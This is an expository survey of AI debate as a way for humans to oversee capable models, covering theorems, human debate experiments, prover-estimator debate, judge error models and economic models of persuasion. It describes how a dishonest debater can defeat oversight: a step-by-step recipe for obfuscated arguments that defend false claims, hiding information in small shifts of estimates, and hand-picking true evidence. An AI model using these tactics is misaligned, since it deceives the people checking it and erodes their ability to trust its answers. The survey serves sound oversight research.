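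The honest debaters must be able to do or check the whole task and predict human judgement accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may assume too much of AI systems. The judge must be right about the disputed step. The task must also have a written record of manageable length that people could verify in full, given enough patience. Debate under these conditions saves human effort on work that people could check in principle, but the proofs don't cover work that people couldn't check.

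Real people also disagree with each other, so the main theorem treats each human judgement as probabilistic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to combine existing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear flaws. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so the judge polls human raters. Alice wins the point if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

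This version also requires stability, which means that small errors in the individual judgements must not add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 judgements all come out yes, and each is certain to. If each probability falls to 99.9%, the chance that they all come out yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is more than 600. The judge's work grows with K², so the protocol would save no work on a task of about 1,000 steps. It saves work only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps.

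Even a stable task requires a great many human judgements in the protocol as written. For K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, which by the formula takes about 20 million samples of human opinion on the one disputed step. A tighter analysis would presumably reduce this number a good deal, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof language Lean uses different constants. But "a constant number of human judgements" means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the task, so it can still be large.

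### Why there has to be an opponent

Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s that a weak verifier can check any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover, without a second debater. But the proof requires a complete mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgement, so theorists have to treat it as a black box that returns answers without reasons. Unlike the single-prover theorem, the debate theorem still holds when the computation includes a black box.

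Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a conclusion depends on every one of many human judgements being right, a verifier facing a single prover has to check them all. If a contract has 10,000 clauses and one is ruinous, a judge who reads 20 at random has a 0.2% chance of finding it, but an opponent who knows where it is can show it to the judge.

Chen and colleagues also show when the opponent is unnecessary. If the conclusion would stay the same unless a sizeable share of the judgements were wrong, random checks are enough, because a lie can change the conclusion only by involving many false judgements. They think many tasks could meet this condition through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The contract does not meet it, because one clause can ruin the whole agreement.

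They want to avoid debate because it assumes two equally able and properly motivated debaters, one of whom is truthful. The 2023 theorem partly answers this objection, since an honest debater who meets its conditions wins even against a far more capable liar. It doesn't show how training would produce an honest debater.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

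They represent a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The number of gates is the circuit's size. They prove that the judge never needs to read more than log(size) + 3 bits, where the logarithm is to base 2. For a circuit of a million gates, the proof runs as follows:

1. Alice, who says the answer is 0, writes down the output of every gate, a million bits in all.
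2. Bob, who says the answer is 1, writes down the number of one gate where he says Alice went wrong. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, this takes 20 bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits and then three of Alice's, namely the output of that gate and its two inputs. Everyone knows the circuit's design, so the judge can tell whether the output follows from the inputs.

The judge has read 23 bits. If the answer is 0, Alice can fill in every gate correctly and Bob has nothing to point to. If the answer is 1, a correct record would end in 1, so Alice must have either made a false entry or written a 1 at the final gate, and Bob points to whichever she did.

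The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict in her favour, and Bob points to a step that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the problems debate can decide efficiently are exactly those it can decide when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, for an input of n bits. This class is PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice fixed in advance for each input length. The judge must read at least log n bits for any question whose answer can depend on every bit of the input, and choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

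Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the judge needs to read only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum, and the bound would be 63 bits if an ordinary judge's reasoning took a circuit of n³ gates. Both figures are tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

A longer transcript helps in these proofs because writing out more steps makes each step small enough for the judge to check, and the opponent points to the step in dispute so the judge doesn't have to read the rest. A circuit of a billion gates gives Alice a thousand times as much to write as a circuit of a million, but the judge reads 33 bits instead of 23. Without Bob, the judge would not have time to read even the million-bit record. The proofs therefore don't support the idea that judges become more accurate by reading more argument.

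Bits are also an imperfect measure of human effort. Anyone can apply a gate's fixed rule without context, but a contract clause may make sense only to someone who has read the definitions ten pages earlier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models show the same efficiency.

### What the proofs assume

All these theorems are about the verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win in many ways and may choose among them for reasons of its own. In the caffeine example, Alice's estimates only have to be accurate to within a tolerance, so she can shift each one slightly up or down without losing. The pattern of shifts can carry information about something the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of hidden information can grow in proportion to the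 number of rounds, even when every estimate passes and the verdict is correct. They propose checking for persistent bias across several rounds at once, which reduces the hidden information but doesn't eliminate it. They also worry that a debater could mislead a judge by its choice and framing of true evidence. This is plausible, but they don't prove it, because their mathematics covers only hidden information.

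For the verdict itself, the proofs depend on three idealisations.

The proofs assume that the judge is right about the final step. In doubly-efficient debate, the correct answer is by definition the one people would reach by judging every step. If people are consistently wrong about some kind of step, even a perfect debate will reproduce their mistake. The 2023 theorem allows for random variation between judges, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic error as an open problem.

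**The claim reduces to steps that a person can check.** *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post on the 2023 work, addresses the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning may not break down this way. The post argues that human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and that by a widely held thesis any computation can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. So a version in human-sized steps should exist. But even with only a polynomial slowdown, that version could be too long for any AI system to write out. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its whole training data, and justifying that rule to a person might mean going through much of the data again.

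**The debaters can find the error.** In the simple protocol, this follows from the other conditions because Alice writes out every step and Bob can redo the work. When the full record is too long to write, the debaters must start from the AI system's own larger steps and expand only the one in dispute. Bob may then know that one of Alice's steps is false without knowing which, and the proof no longer guarantees that he will win.

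## False arguments whose error nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that some arguments in debates between people contained errors that neither debater could locate. This became a problem after the researchers had found rules to stop a series of simpler tricks. They had no rule to stop it, and they suspected that it limits amplification as well as debate.

### The physics debates

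Their project tried Irving and colleagues' protocol with human debaters and human judges on physics problems, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Crowd workers judged poorly at first, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the researchers introduced a screening test. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, since the debate problems had to be too hard for the judge to solve alone.

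The dishonest side had many ways to confuse these judges. The researchers dealt with each problem by changing the rules.

| Problem | Rule that addressed it |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater gives vague answers and steers away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, one disputed claim goes on to the next round, and the last round decides the winner |
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Every round includes the question "given these claims, which answer is better?", and the honest debater can take the dispute there |
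| A debater uses an ambiguous phrase and settles its meaning later | Cross-examination of a copy that doesn't know which part is in dispute |
| Nobody can agree whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | Debaters argue about which of two answers is better |
| The dishonest debater returns to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs part of a debater's score |
| A debater overstates a probability | A scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities replaces winning and losing |

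For cross-examination, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement could stand in for the copy.

Scoring a debate only as a win or a loss rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. The claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and each time the dishonest debater's figure looks better. Barnes and Christiano switched to a score based on the logarithm of the stated probability. Under that score, the dishonest debater gets about 0.02 points more than the honest one on each of those 98 occasions but about 5.3 points less on each of the other two, and so does clearly worse overall.

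They also had to handle an honest debater who knows that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a 50% chance doesn't express this, because it leaves open that both are true. So the rules allow conditional answers, such as that A has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is, B has no chance. This works for two claims but causes problems when there are hundreds.

### Looking honest wherever anyone looks

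Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often produce an obfuscated argument, which fits this description:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
- A small number of flawed steps make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a search without clues will probably miss them.
- Neither debater knows which steps are flawed, so the honest debater can only say that each has a small chance of being wrong.

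This is harmful mainly because honest arguments can look the same. A true conclusion may also need a long argument in which any single error would be fatal, and a dishonest critic can insist that it contains one. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater calls sound and the other calls unsound, and neither debater can point to a particular step.

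The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. Sometimes that claim is false, or the honest debater doesn't know whether it's true. Sometimes the honest debater does know, but only from having seen many similar problems, and can't turn that experience into an argument.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random finds the error 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, all 20 steps are correct, as they would be in an argument with no errors. If the judge started out thinking the argument was equally likely to be true or false, finding 20 correct steps would lower the chance that it was false only to 49.5%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the error. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were wrong, checking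 20 would reveal an error in a false argument about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate is reliable only for arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, unless there is some special reason to think the debaters can find the flaws.

As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than checking every claim. The honest arguments were complex too. Two that they drew out had around 30 claims each, with less than half the argument expanded. The two sides' probabilities for the final claims differed by at most four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

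This shows that skilled people can build such arguments, but it doesn't measure how often they win. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically". The benefit to the dishonest side was also harder to see in free-form debates, because that side already had many easier tricks.

### Does RSA-2048 have prime factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that such a number is composite without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that factors exist.

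Bob, who is honest here, says that the number is composite because the test classifies it as composite. He supports the test with two claims: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test identifies composite numbers correctly. Alice says that the number is prime. She picks a value X and also makes two claims: the number has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. Her claims only need to cover the range up to the number's square root, because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. She chooses X so that her two claims look equally likely to be true.

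Bob knows that one of Alice's claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could factor the number by halving the range about 1,000 times. He can't, so he has to say that he isn't sure which claim is wrong. Alice can say the same about Bob's two claims. However far they expand the two arguments, all of Bob's claims and nearly all of Alice's are true.

The example depends on factoring being hard. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras still knew of no polynomial-time method for factoring when they revised *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) in July 2026, and the security of RSA encryption depends on the same difficulty.

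Barnes and Christiano don't believe this example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring. If so, the absence of a known error would count in favour of his argument but not Alice's. They worry more about cases where the difference is less obvious, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

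### A recipe

Their general method for defending an answer, whether or not it is true, goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support the answer, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
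4. Do the same again for each of these two new claims.

Formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but someone who is unsure whether A is true can't tell which.

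She then defends "A" with another uncertain statement, B. Her new claims are "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A". She treats "if A, then F" in the same way with a statement C. Exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds, only one of her 1,024 claims is false.

It is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary subjects. In comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes calls it "definitely plausible" that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. Barnes also thinks that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also has doubts, because an obfuscated argument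 has to spread its possible error over many claims, and outside special cases like factoring that may be hard to do without a contradiction appearing.

### How much debate can still verify

The result that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have. They hoped that trained models would represent huge arguments compactly and could spell out just the disputed part for the judge. Obfuscated arguments undermine this hope, because a debater with limited computing power may not know which part to spell out. They write that this leaves debate with only the class MA.

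MA is named after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly using random choices. A problem is in MA if some proof convinces Arthur at least two thirds of the time when the answer is yes, and no proof convinces him more than one third of the time when the answer is no. Repeating the check can make errors arbitrarily rare, so MA is much like NP with a small chance of error. Proofs in NEXP, by contrast, can be exponentially long.

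One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Doubly-efficient debate later used the same approach.

Barnes and Christiano think that much of what experts know has no short proof, so the restriction matters. An expert can be right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step. An honest debater who has to spell out what they have learned from experience may end up defending a long, fragile argument that looks just like an obfuscated one.

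Amplification has the same problem even though nobody argues for the false side. According to a short reply under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent is a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Suppose a person wants to know whether a program is secure and asks copies of the model about 1,000 parts of the code. The copies call every part secure but are wrong about one. The person concludes from their answers that the program is secure, and the model learns to give that answer. Without checking all 1,000 parts, the person can't tell this decomposition from one that gave the right answer.

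### Planted questions

An early proposed fix was to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring example, Bob chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy confidently says there is no such factor when there is one, Bob has caught Alice claiming knowledge she doesn't have.

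*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this doesn't work in general. The planted question must be indistinguishable from the real ones, or Alice will admit ignorance on it and bluff on the others. But for some puzzles built on cryptographic hash functions, creating such a question along with its solution is as hard as solving one. According to the post, there was also no usable definition of when two questions are similar enough for a failure on one to count against the other.

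### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, the critic, Bob, no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
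2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives each subclaim a probability, which can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Random draws settle the subclaims according to Bob's probabilities, and an agreed rule gives the resulting answer to the larger claim. Averaged over many draws, this shows what Bob's new probabilities imply about that claim.
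5. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats on it with higher stakes. In the last round, the judge's own verdict replaces the random draws.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. He adds that if the first nine are true, the tenth must be false, so his estimates are consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. Nine times in ten it is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is therefore zero, and it would also be zero if she said that 90% was too high. She can expect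 to gain only if she knows something about where the flaw is that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

So it matters that Bob knows what Alice knows. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol assumes two copies of the same model, or very similar ones. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

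Suppose Alice is honest and Bob denies a true claim. Bob can keep lying about the subclaims, but eventually he has to either contradict his earlier estimates or face the judge with a wrong one. Alice then collects a reward that outweighs any earlier losses, because the stakes rise every round.

The main theorem gives guarantees for these two cases. The first version contained an error, which the July 2026 revision corrects. In the corrected proof, d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to errors in its parts.

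On all but a small share of questions, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument's sensitivity is at most ρ, she can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. For any strategy she uses, some estimator with computing power comparable to hers keeps her average reward below her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term. With ρ = 4 and three rounds (d = 3), Alice can earn about 0.0039 if she is always right, but only about 0.0023 plus the error term if she is right 60% of the time. She therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

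The guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice may still give a wrong answer undetected on a particular one. It also assumes that Bob has adapted to Alice's strategy, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. Nobody could run the procedure that constructs the estimator, because each step needs the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims per round, which is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each round has to use few subclaims.

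### Honest arguments that fail the stability test

Like K in doubly-efficient debate, ρ limits how much errors can grow, but it applies to each split rather than to the whole argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows what this means for different kinds of argument. Suppose a claim rests on 99 subclaims.

| The claim is true if | The evidence | ρ |
|---|---|---|
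| A majority of 99 papers support it | 66 do | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers support it | 50 do | 50 |
| All 99 steps are correct | All 99 are | 99 |

In the last row, a dishonest Bob attacks a delicate but correct argument. He denies the conclusion and says that exactly one of the 99 steps is wrong, but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each step about a 99% chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob's estimate is off by only about one percentage point. For her to come out ahead, the stakes have to rise 99-fold in each round. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in the same way, so training would take about as much work as checking every step.

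The stability requirement therefore excludes honest arguments that a single error could overturn, including long deductions and claims that a contract has no harmful clause. It is also easier to meet when arguing that something has a flaw than when arguing that it has none. The claim that a program has a security hole in line 40 depends on one subclaim and is stable, while the claim that the program has no security holes depends on every line.

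Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasise that their protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, since a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument. Barnes replies that safety was never the hard part, because a judge can be safe from obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to tell them apart from honest arguments that are just as long and fragile, and Barnes doesn't think the protocol solves the original examples. Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving, wondered whether most people had understood the problem that way, and thought the result should change the minds of those who hadn't. Barnes seems to be right, at least about the physics debates, because an honest debater whose only argument has 30 fragile claims would still lose.

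How serious that loss is depends on how often the truth can be supported only by fragile arguments. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step but collapses if one judgement is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important claims fall into two groups. Some would need every step to be exactly right, as in a mathematical proof, and a proof checker such as Lean could verify them. Others would rest on noisy evidence and tolerate errors. A contract fits neither group, because it is as fragile as a proof but a person has to judge what each clause means.

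More evidence can sometimes make a fragile argument stable. If five independent sources are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that enough independent evidence for the basic claims always makes a stable argument possible. But if all five sources copied the same study, the majority is right only 90% of the time, and the protocol doesn't check for this. According to the 2025 version of the paper, independence then becomes a condition for safety too.

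### A limit on any such protocol

In 2025 it was an open question whether a better protocol could do without stability. Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, gave a partial answer in October 2026. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a single claim the judge can check.

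Bob can pick a subclaim at random, without knowing which ones are false or estimating how likely each is to be true. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her and the majority are really against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over three such levels, a single debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, and about 190 debates are enough to expose it with 95% probability, even though the full argument has nearly a million final claims. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate offers.

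They also prove that this can't be improved much. If a decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgement to check it reliably, even when an honest Bob helps the judge. The proof assumes that the final claims are all different and treats human judgement as a black box, as in all earlier theoretical work on debate.

This limit may be avoidable when the black box has a known structure. Chen and colleagues show that if the black box that supplies the answers behaves like a certain kind of simple polynomial, a verifier needs only one query and no second debater. They can put a database into this form. Li and colleagues doubt that methods that open the black box can be adapted to human judgement.

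### A first implementation

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) followed the 2025 version of the theory and trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. Stronger models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou updated the estimator on the judges' labels after every batch of debates, and the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

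With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its starting point. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the protocol, but they call the failure structural and not just a result of small models. Their evidence doesn't establish that it is structural. A debate can't test whether the incentives work if the prover can't split a claim sensibly. Their debates were also too shallow for serious obfuscation, and they didn't measure it.

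Nobody has yet measured how often honest arguments are stable in practice. Pfau proposes testing this with questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct but unusual proof, so the honest one would have to argue from a sense of what is natural, and it isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that. Irving thinks most oversight experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes would like fewer experiments that test for a statistically significant gain over a baseline, and more that test whether well-trained judges who engage deeply with a debate reach the right answer almost every time.

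## Models of judges who make mistakes

The proofs assume that the judge is right about the last step, or at least that mistakes vary at random from one judge to the next. Real judges get tired, misread things and share prejudices. Adding judges can help correct mistakes caused by tiredness or misreading, but not those caused by a prejudice all the judges share.

### Random errors and repetition

Small error rates compound over a long argument. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being right, and a judge has an independent 1% chance of misjudging each one, the judge makes at least one mistake in 63% of such arguments.

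Repeating each judgment a few times largely fixes this. If three people judge every step and the majority decides, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Over 100 steps, the chance of any error falls from 63% to about 3%. With five people per step, it falls to about 0.1%.

For voting to help, the judges have to vote at each step of the argument. Suppose instead that three people each work through the whole argument alone and then vote on a yes-or-no conclusion, and that each gets the conclusion wrong if they made any mistake. Each is right 37% of the time, and the majority is right only about 30% of the time.

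Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 explains when voting helps and when it hurts. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more reliable than one voter, and a large enough majority is almost certainly right. With voters who are right 60% of the time, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a jury of 101 about 98%. With voters who are right 40% of the time, the figures are about 25% and 2%. So if debate lifts individual judges even slightly above even odds on a hard question, a large enough jury can be very reliable, but if most judges still believe the liar, adding jurors makes the wrong verdict more likely.

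All of this assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Suppose judges still get 1% of steps wrong, but they all get the same steps wrong, perhaps because those steps use a word that everyone misunderstands. An argument of 100 randomly chosen steps then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such step, however many judges vote. Model judges are especially prone to this problem, since eight votes from one model can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

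*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compares debate with a simple form of repetition. It builds on a 2018 experiment in which a judge had to classify an image after seeing only a few of its pixels. When the judge was fixed, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate did barely better than repetition, which here meant an ensemble of the same judge looking at random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed mostly to limit reward hacking rather than work as the complexity proofs describe. When judges learned from the agents' actual play, debate was about as effective as consultancy. Classifying an image is very different from judging a research plan, but the comparison with repetition is useful, because a debate result that only matches repetition is no evidence that the arguments themselves help.

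### One person questioning one model

In the debate theorems, human judgement is correct by definition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this convention in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which analyses one person questioning one model about a claim that is true or false whatever the person thinks. The person repeatedly asks for a detail and checks it. They reject the claim if one check fails, accept it once enough checks pass, and reject it by default if they run out of rounds first.

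The guarantee requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, no matter how the model answers. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model says a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser picks requirements at random and compares them with fixed records. The model's clarifications may help the organiser choose later checks, but they don't count as evidence.

In this model, more checking makes the organiser reject more perfect schedules as well as more bad ones. Suppose a bad schedule breaks one requirement in ten, and the organiser gets 1% of checks wrong, sometimes missing a conflict and sometimes imagining one. A bad schedule then passes 27 checks in a row just under 5% of the time, but a perfect schedule passes them only 76% of the time. With 41 checks, a bad schedule passes less than 1% of the time and a perfect one 66% of the time. A longer review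 also leaves the organiser less effort for each check, which could raise the error rate.

Several small checks can still be better than one large one. A person checking the product of two big tables of numbers could redo the multiplication or use a shortcut that tests the product against a random list of zeros and ones. A wrong product passes the shortcut at most half the time, so it passes all five of five independent shortcuts at most about 3% of the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, five shortcuts met the error targets, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort did not. But they assumed the figures for mental load rather than measuring them in people.

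They also ran simulations in which a second language model checked the first model's answers to two sets of very hard exam questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. It rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model had deliberately defended. The theory works best for schedules and calculations, where the task itself provides good checks. It is much harder to say how likely a given question is to expose a bad holiday recommendation or research plan.

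### Hand-picked arguments

A judge can understand every statement correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because someone chose which statements to show. Suppose a traveller is considering a hotel that ten guests have reviewed, and thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. Seven of the reviews are favourable if the hotel is good, and three if it is bad. A travel agent who wants the booking can't forge reviews, but shows the traveller only favourable ones, one at a time.

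| Favourable reviews so far | Chance the hotel is good, if the traveller assumes a random sample | Chance the hotel is good, if the traveller knows the agent is choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The agent can produce three favourable reviews for either kind of hotel, so the first three don't help a traveller tell which kind it is. A traveller who takes them for a random sample becomes more confident with each one that the hotel is good, even when it is bad. A traveller who knows how the agent chooses reviews waits for a fourth favourable one, which only a good hotel has. If the agent is allowed to show a fourth review and doesn't, this traveller concludes that the hotel is bad.

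More argument therefore helps the traveller who understands the selection. If the agent may show at most three reviews, this traveller can only guess and is right half the time. If the agent may show four, the traveller is always right. The gain is smaller if one bad hotel in ten also has four favourable reviews. Seeing a fourth review then raises the chance that the hotel is good to 91%, and the traveller is right 95% of the time overall. The traveller is sometimes misled but still gains on average. A judge who really knows the selection rule can't lose on average from seeing more arguments, because the judge can always ignore the extra ones.

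A rival agent who shows the unfavourable reviews can protect the traveller who doesn't understand selection. After each agent has shown three reviews, good and bad hotels look the same. In the fourth round, only one agent has a review left to show, so even a traveller who just counts reviews gets the answer right. Extra rounds help here until one side runs out of material, but only if neither agent can invent a review.

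### What economists have proved about competing persuaders

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) proves general results about persuaders who know the relevant facts and can withhold them but can't lie, because the judge can verify whatever they report. If there is only one persuader, the judge should assume the facts are as unfavorable to the persuader as the report allows. The persuader will then reveal any more favorable facts, and the judge ends up fully informed. This works only if the judge knows what the persuader wants and what the persuader could have revealed.

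Competition between persuaders can make up for a judge's lack of that knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts show that even a naive judge will make the fully informed decision if the persuaders' interests are sufficiently opposed. This requires that whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, some persuader prefers the right decision and can reveal facts that lead the judge to it.

Debaters in AI debate have opposed interests by design, since one debater's win is the other's loss. The assumption that facts can be proved holds only partly. In experiments where the text is hidden from the judge, a tool verifies the debaters' quotations. This comes close to what Milgrom and Roberts assume, but the debaters can still make false claims about what a quotation means. The assumption fails for obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater has no particular fact to show the judge.

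Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, add a limit on time. Suppose the better of two holidays is the one that wins on at least three of five points: weather, cost, food, beaches and journey. Both debaters know which holiday wins each point, but the judge can hear only two points in all. The judge considers all 32 possible combinations of results equally likely. Debaters can't lie about which holiday wins a point.

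If Alice makes both points herself, the best possible judging rule gives the wrong verdict in 4 of the 32 cases. If Alice makes one point and Bob replies with one, the best rule is wrong in 3. Under one such rule, Alice wins unless Bob can truthfully give one of the listed replies.

| Alice says her trip wins on | Bob defeats this by showing that his trip wins on |
|---|---|
| Weather | Cost |
| Cost | Food or journey |
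| Food | Beaches |
| Beaches | Weather or journey |
| Journey | Cost or beaches |

A judge who counted points would learn almost nothing, because each debater can nearly always find one point in their favour. Under the rule used here, whether a reply works depends on the point it answers. Bob can defeat "better food" with "better beaches", but the same reply is useless against "better weather". If Bob has none of the listed replies, the judge learns about points that Alice never mentioned. The judge still makes three errors. Alice wins the debate when her trip is better only on weather and cost, or only on food and beaches, and she loses when her trip is better on weather, food and journey.

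The time limit carries over well to AI debate, which also relies on short exchanges. The judging rule carries over less well because the designer chose it for this problem and the debaters know it, while people usually judge by habit. The errors also matter for theory because they remain even when both debaters play perfectly and the judge never misapplies the rule. They arise because the correct answer depends on adding up separate considerations, the kind of case Irving and colleagues found hard for debate in 2018.

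*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models a persuader who decides what evidence will exist. The example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so without evidence the judge would acquit them all and be right about 70. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this design, sees that an implicated defendant is guilty half the time, and convicts all 60.

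The judge has reasoned perfectly but is right only 70 times, with 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. The prosecutor has raised the number of convictions from zero to 60 without making the judge any more accurate. If an opposing defence lawyer could order further tests, they could have all 60 convicts investigated thoroughly, which would clear the 30 innocent ones and make every verdict correct.

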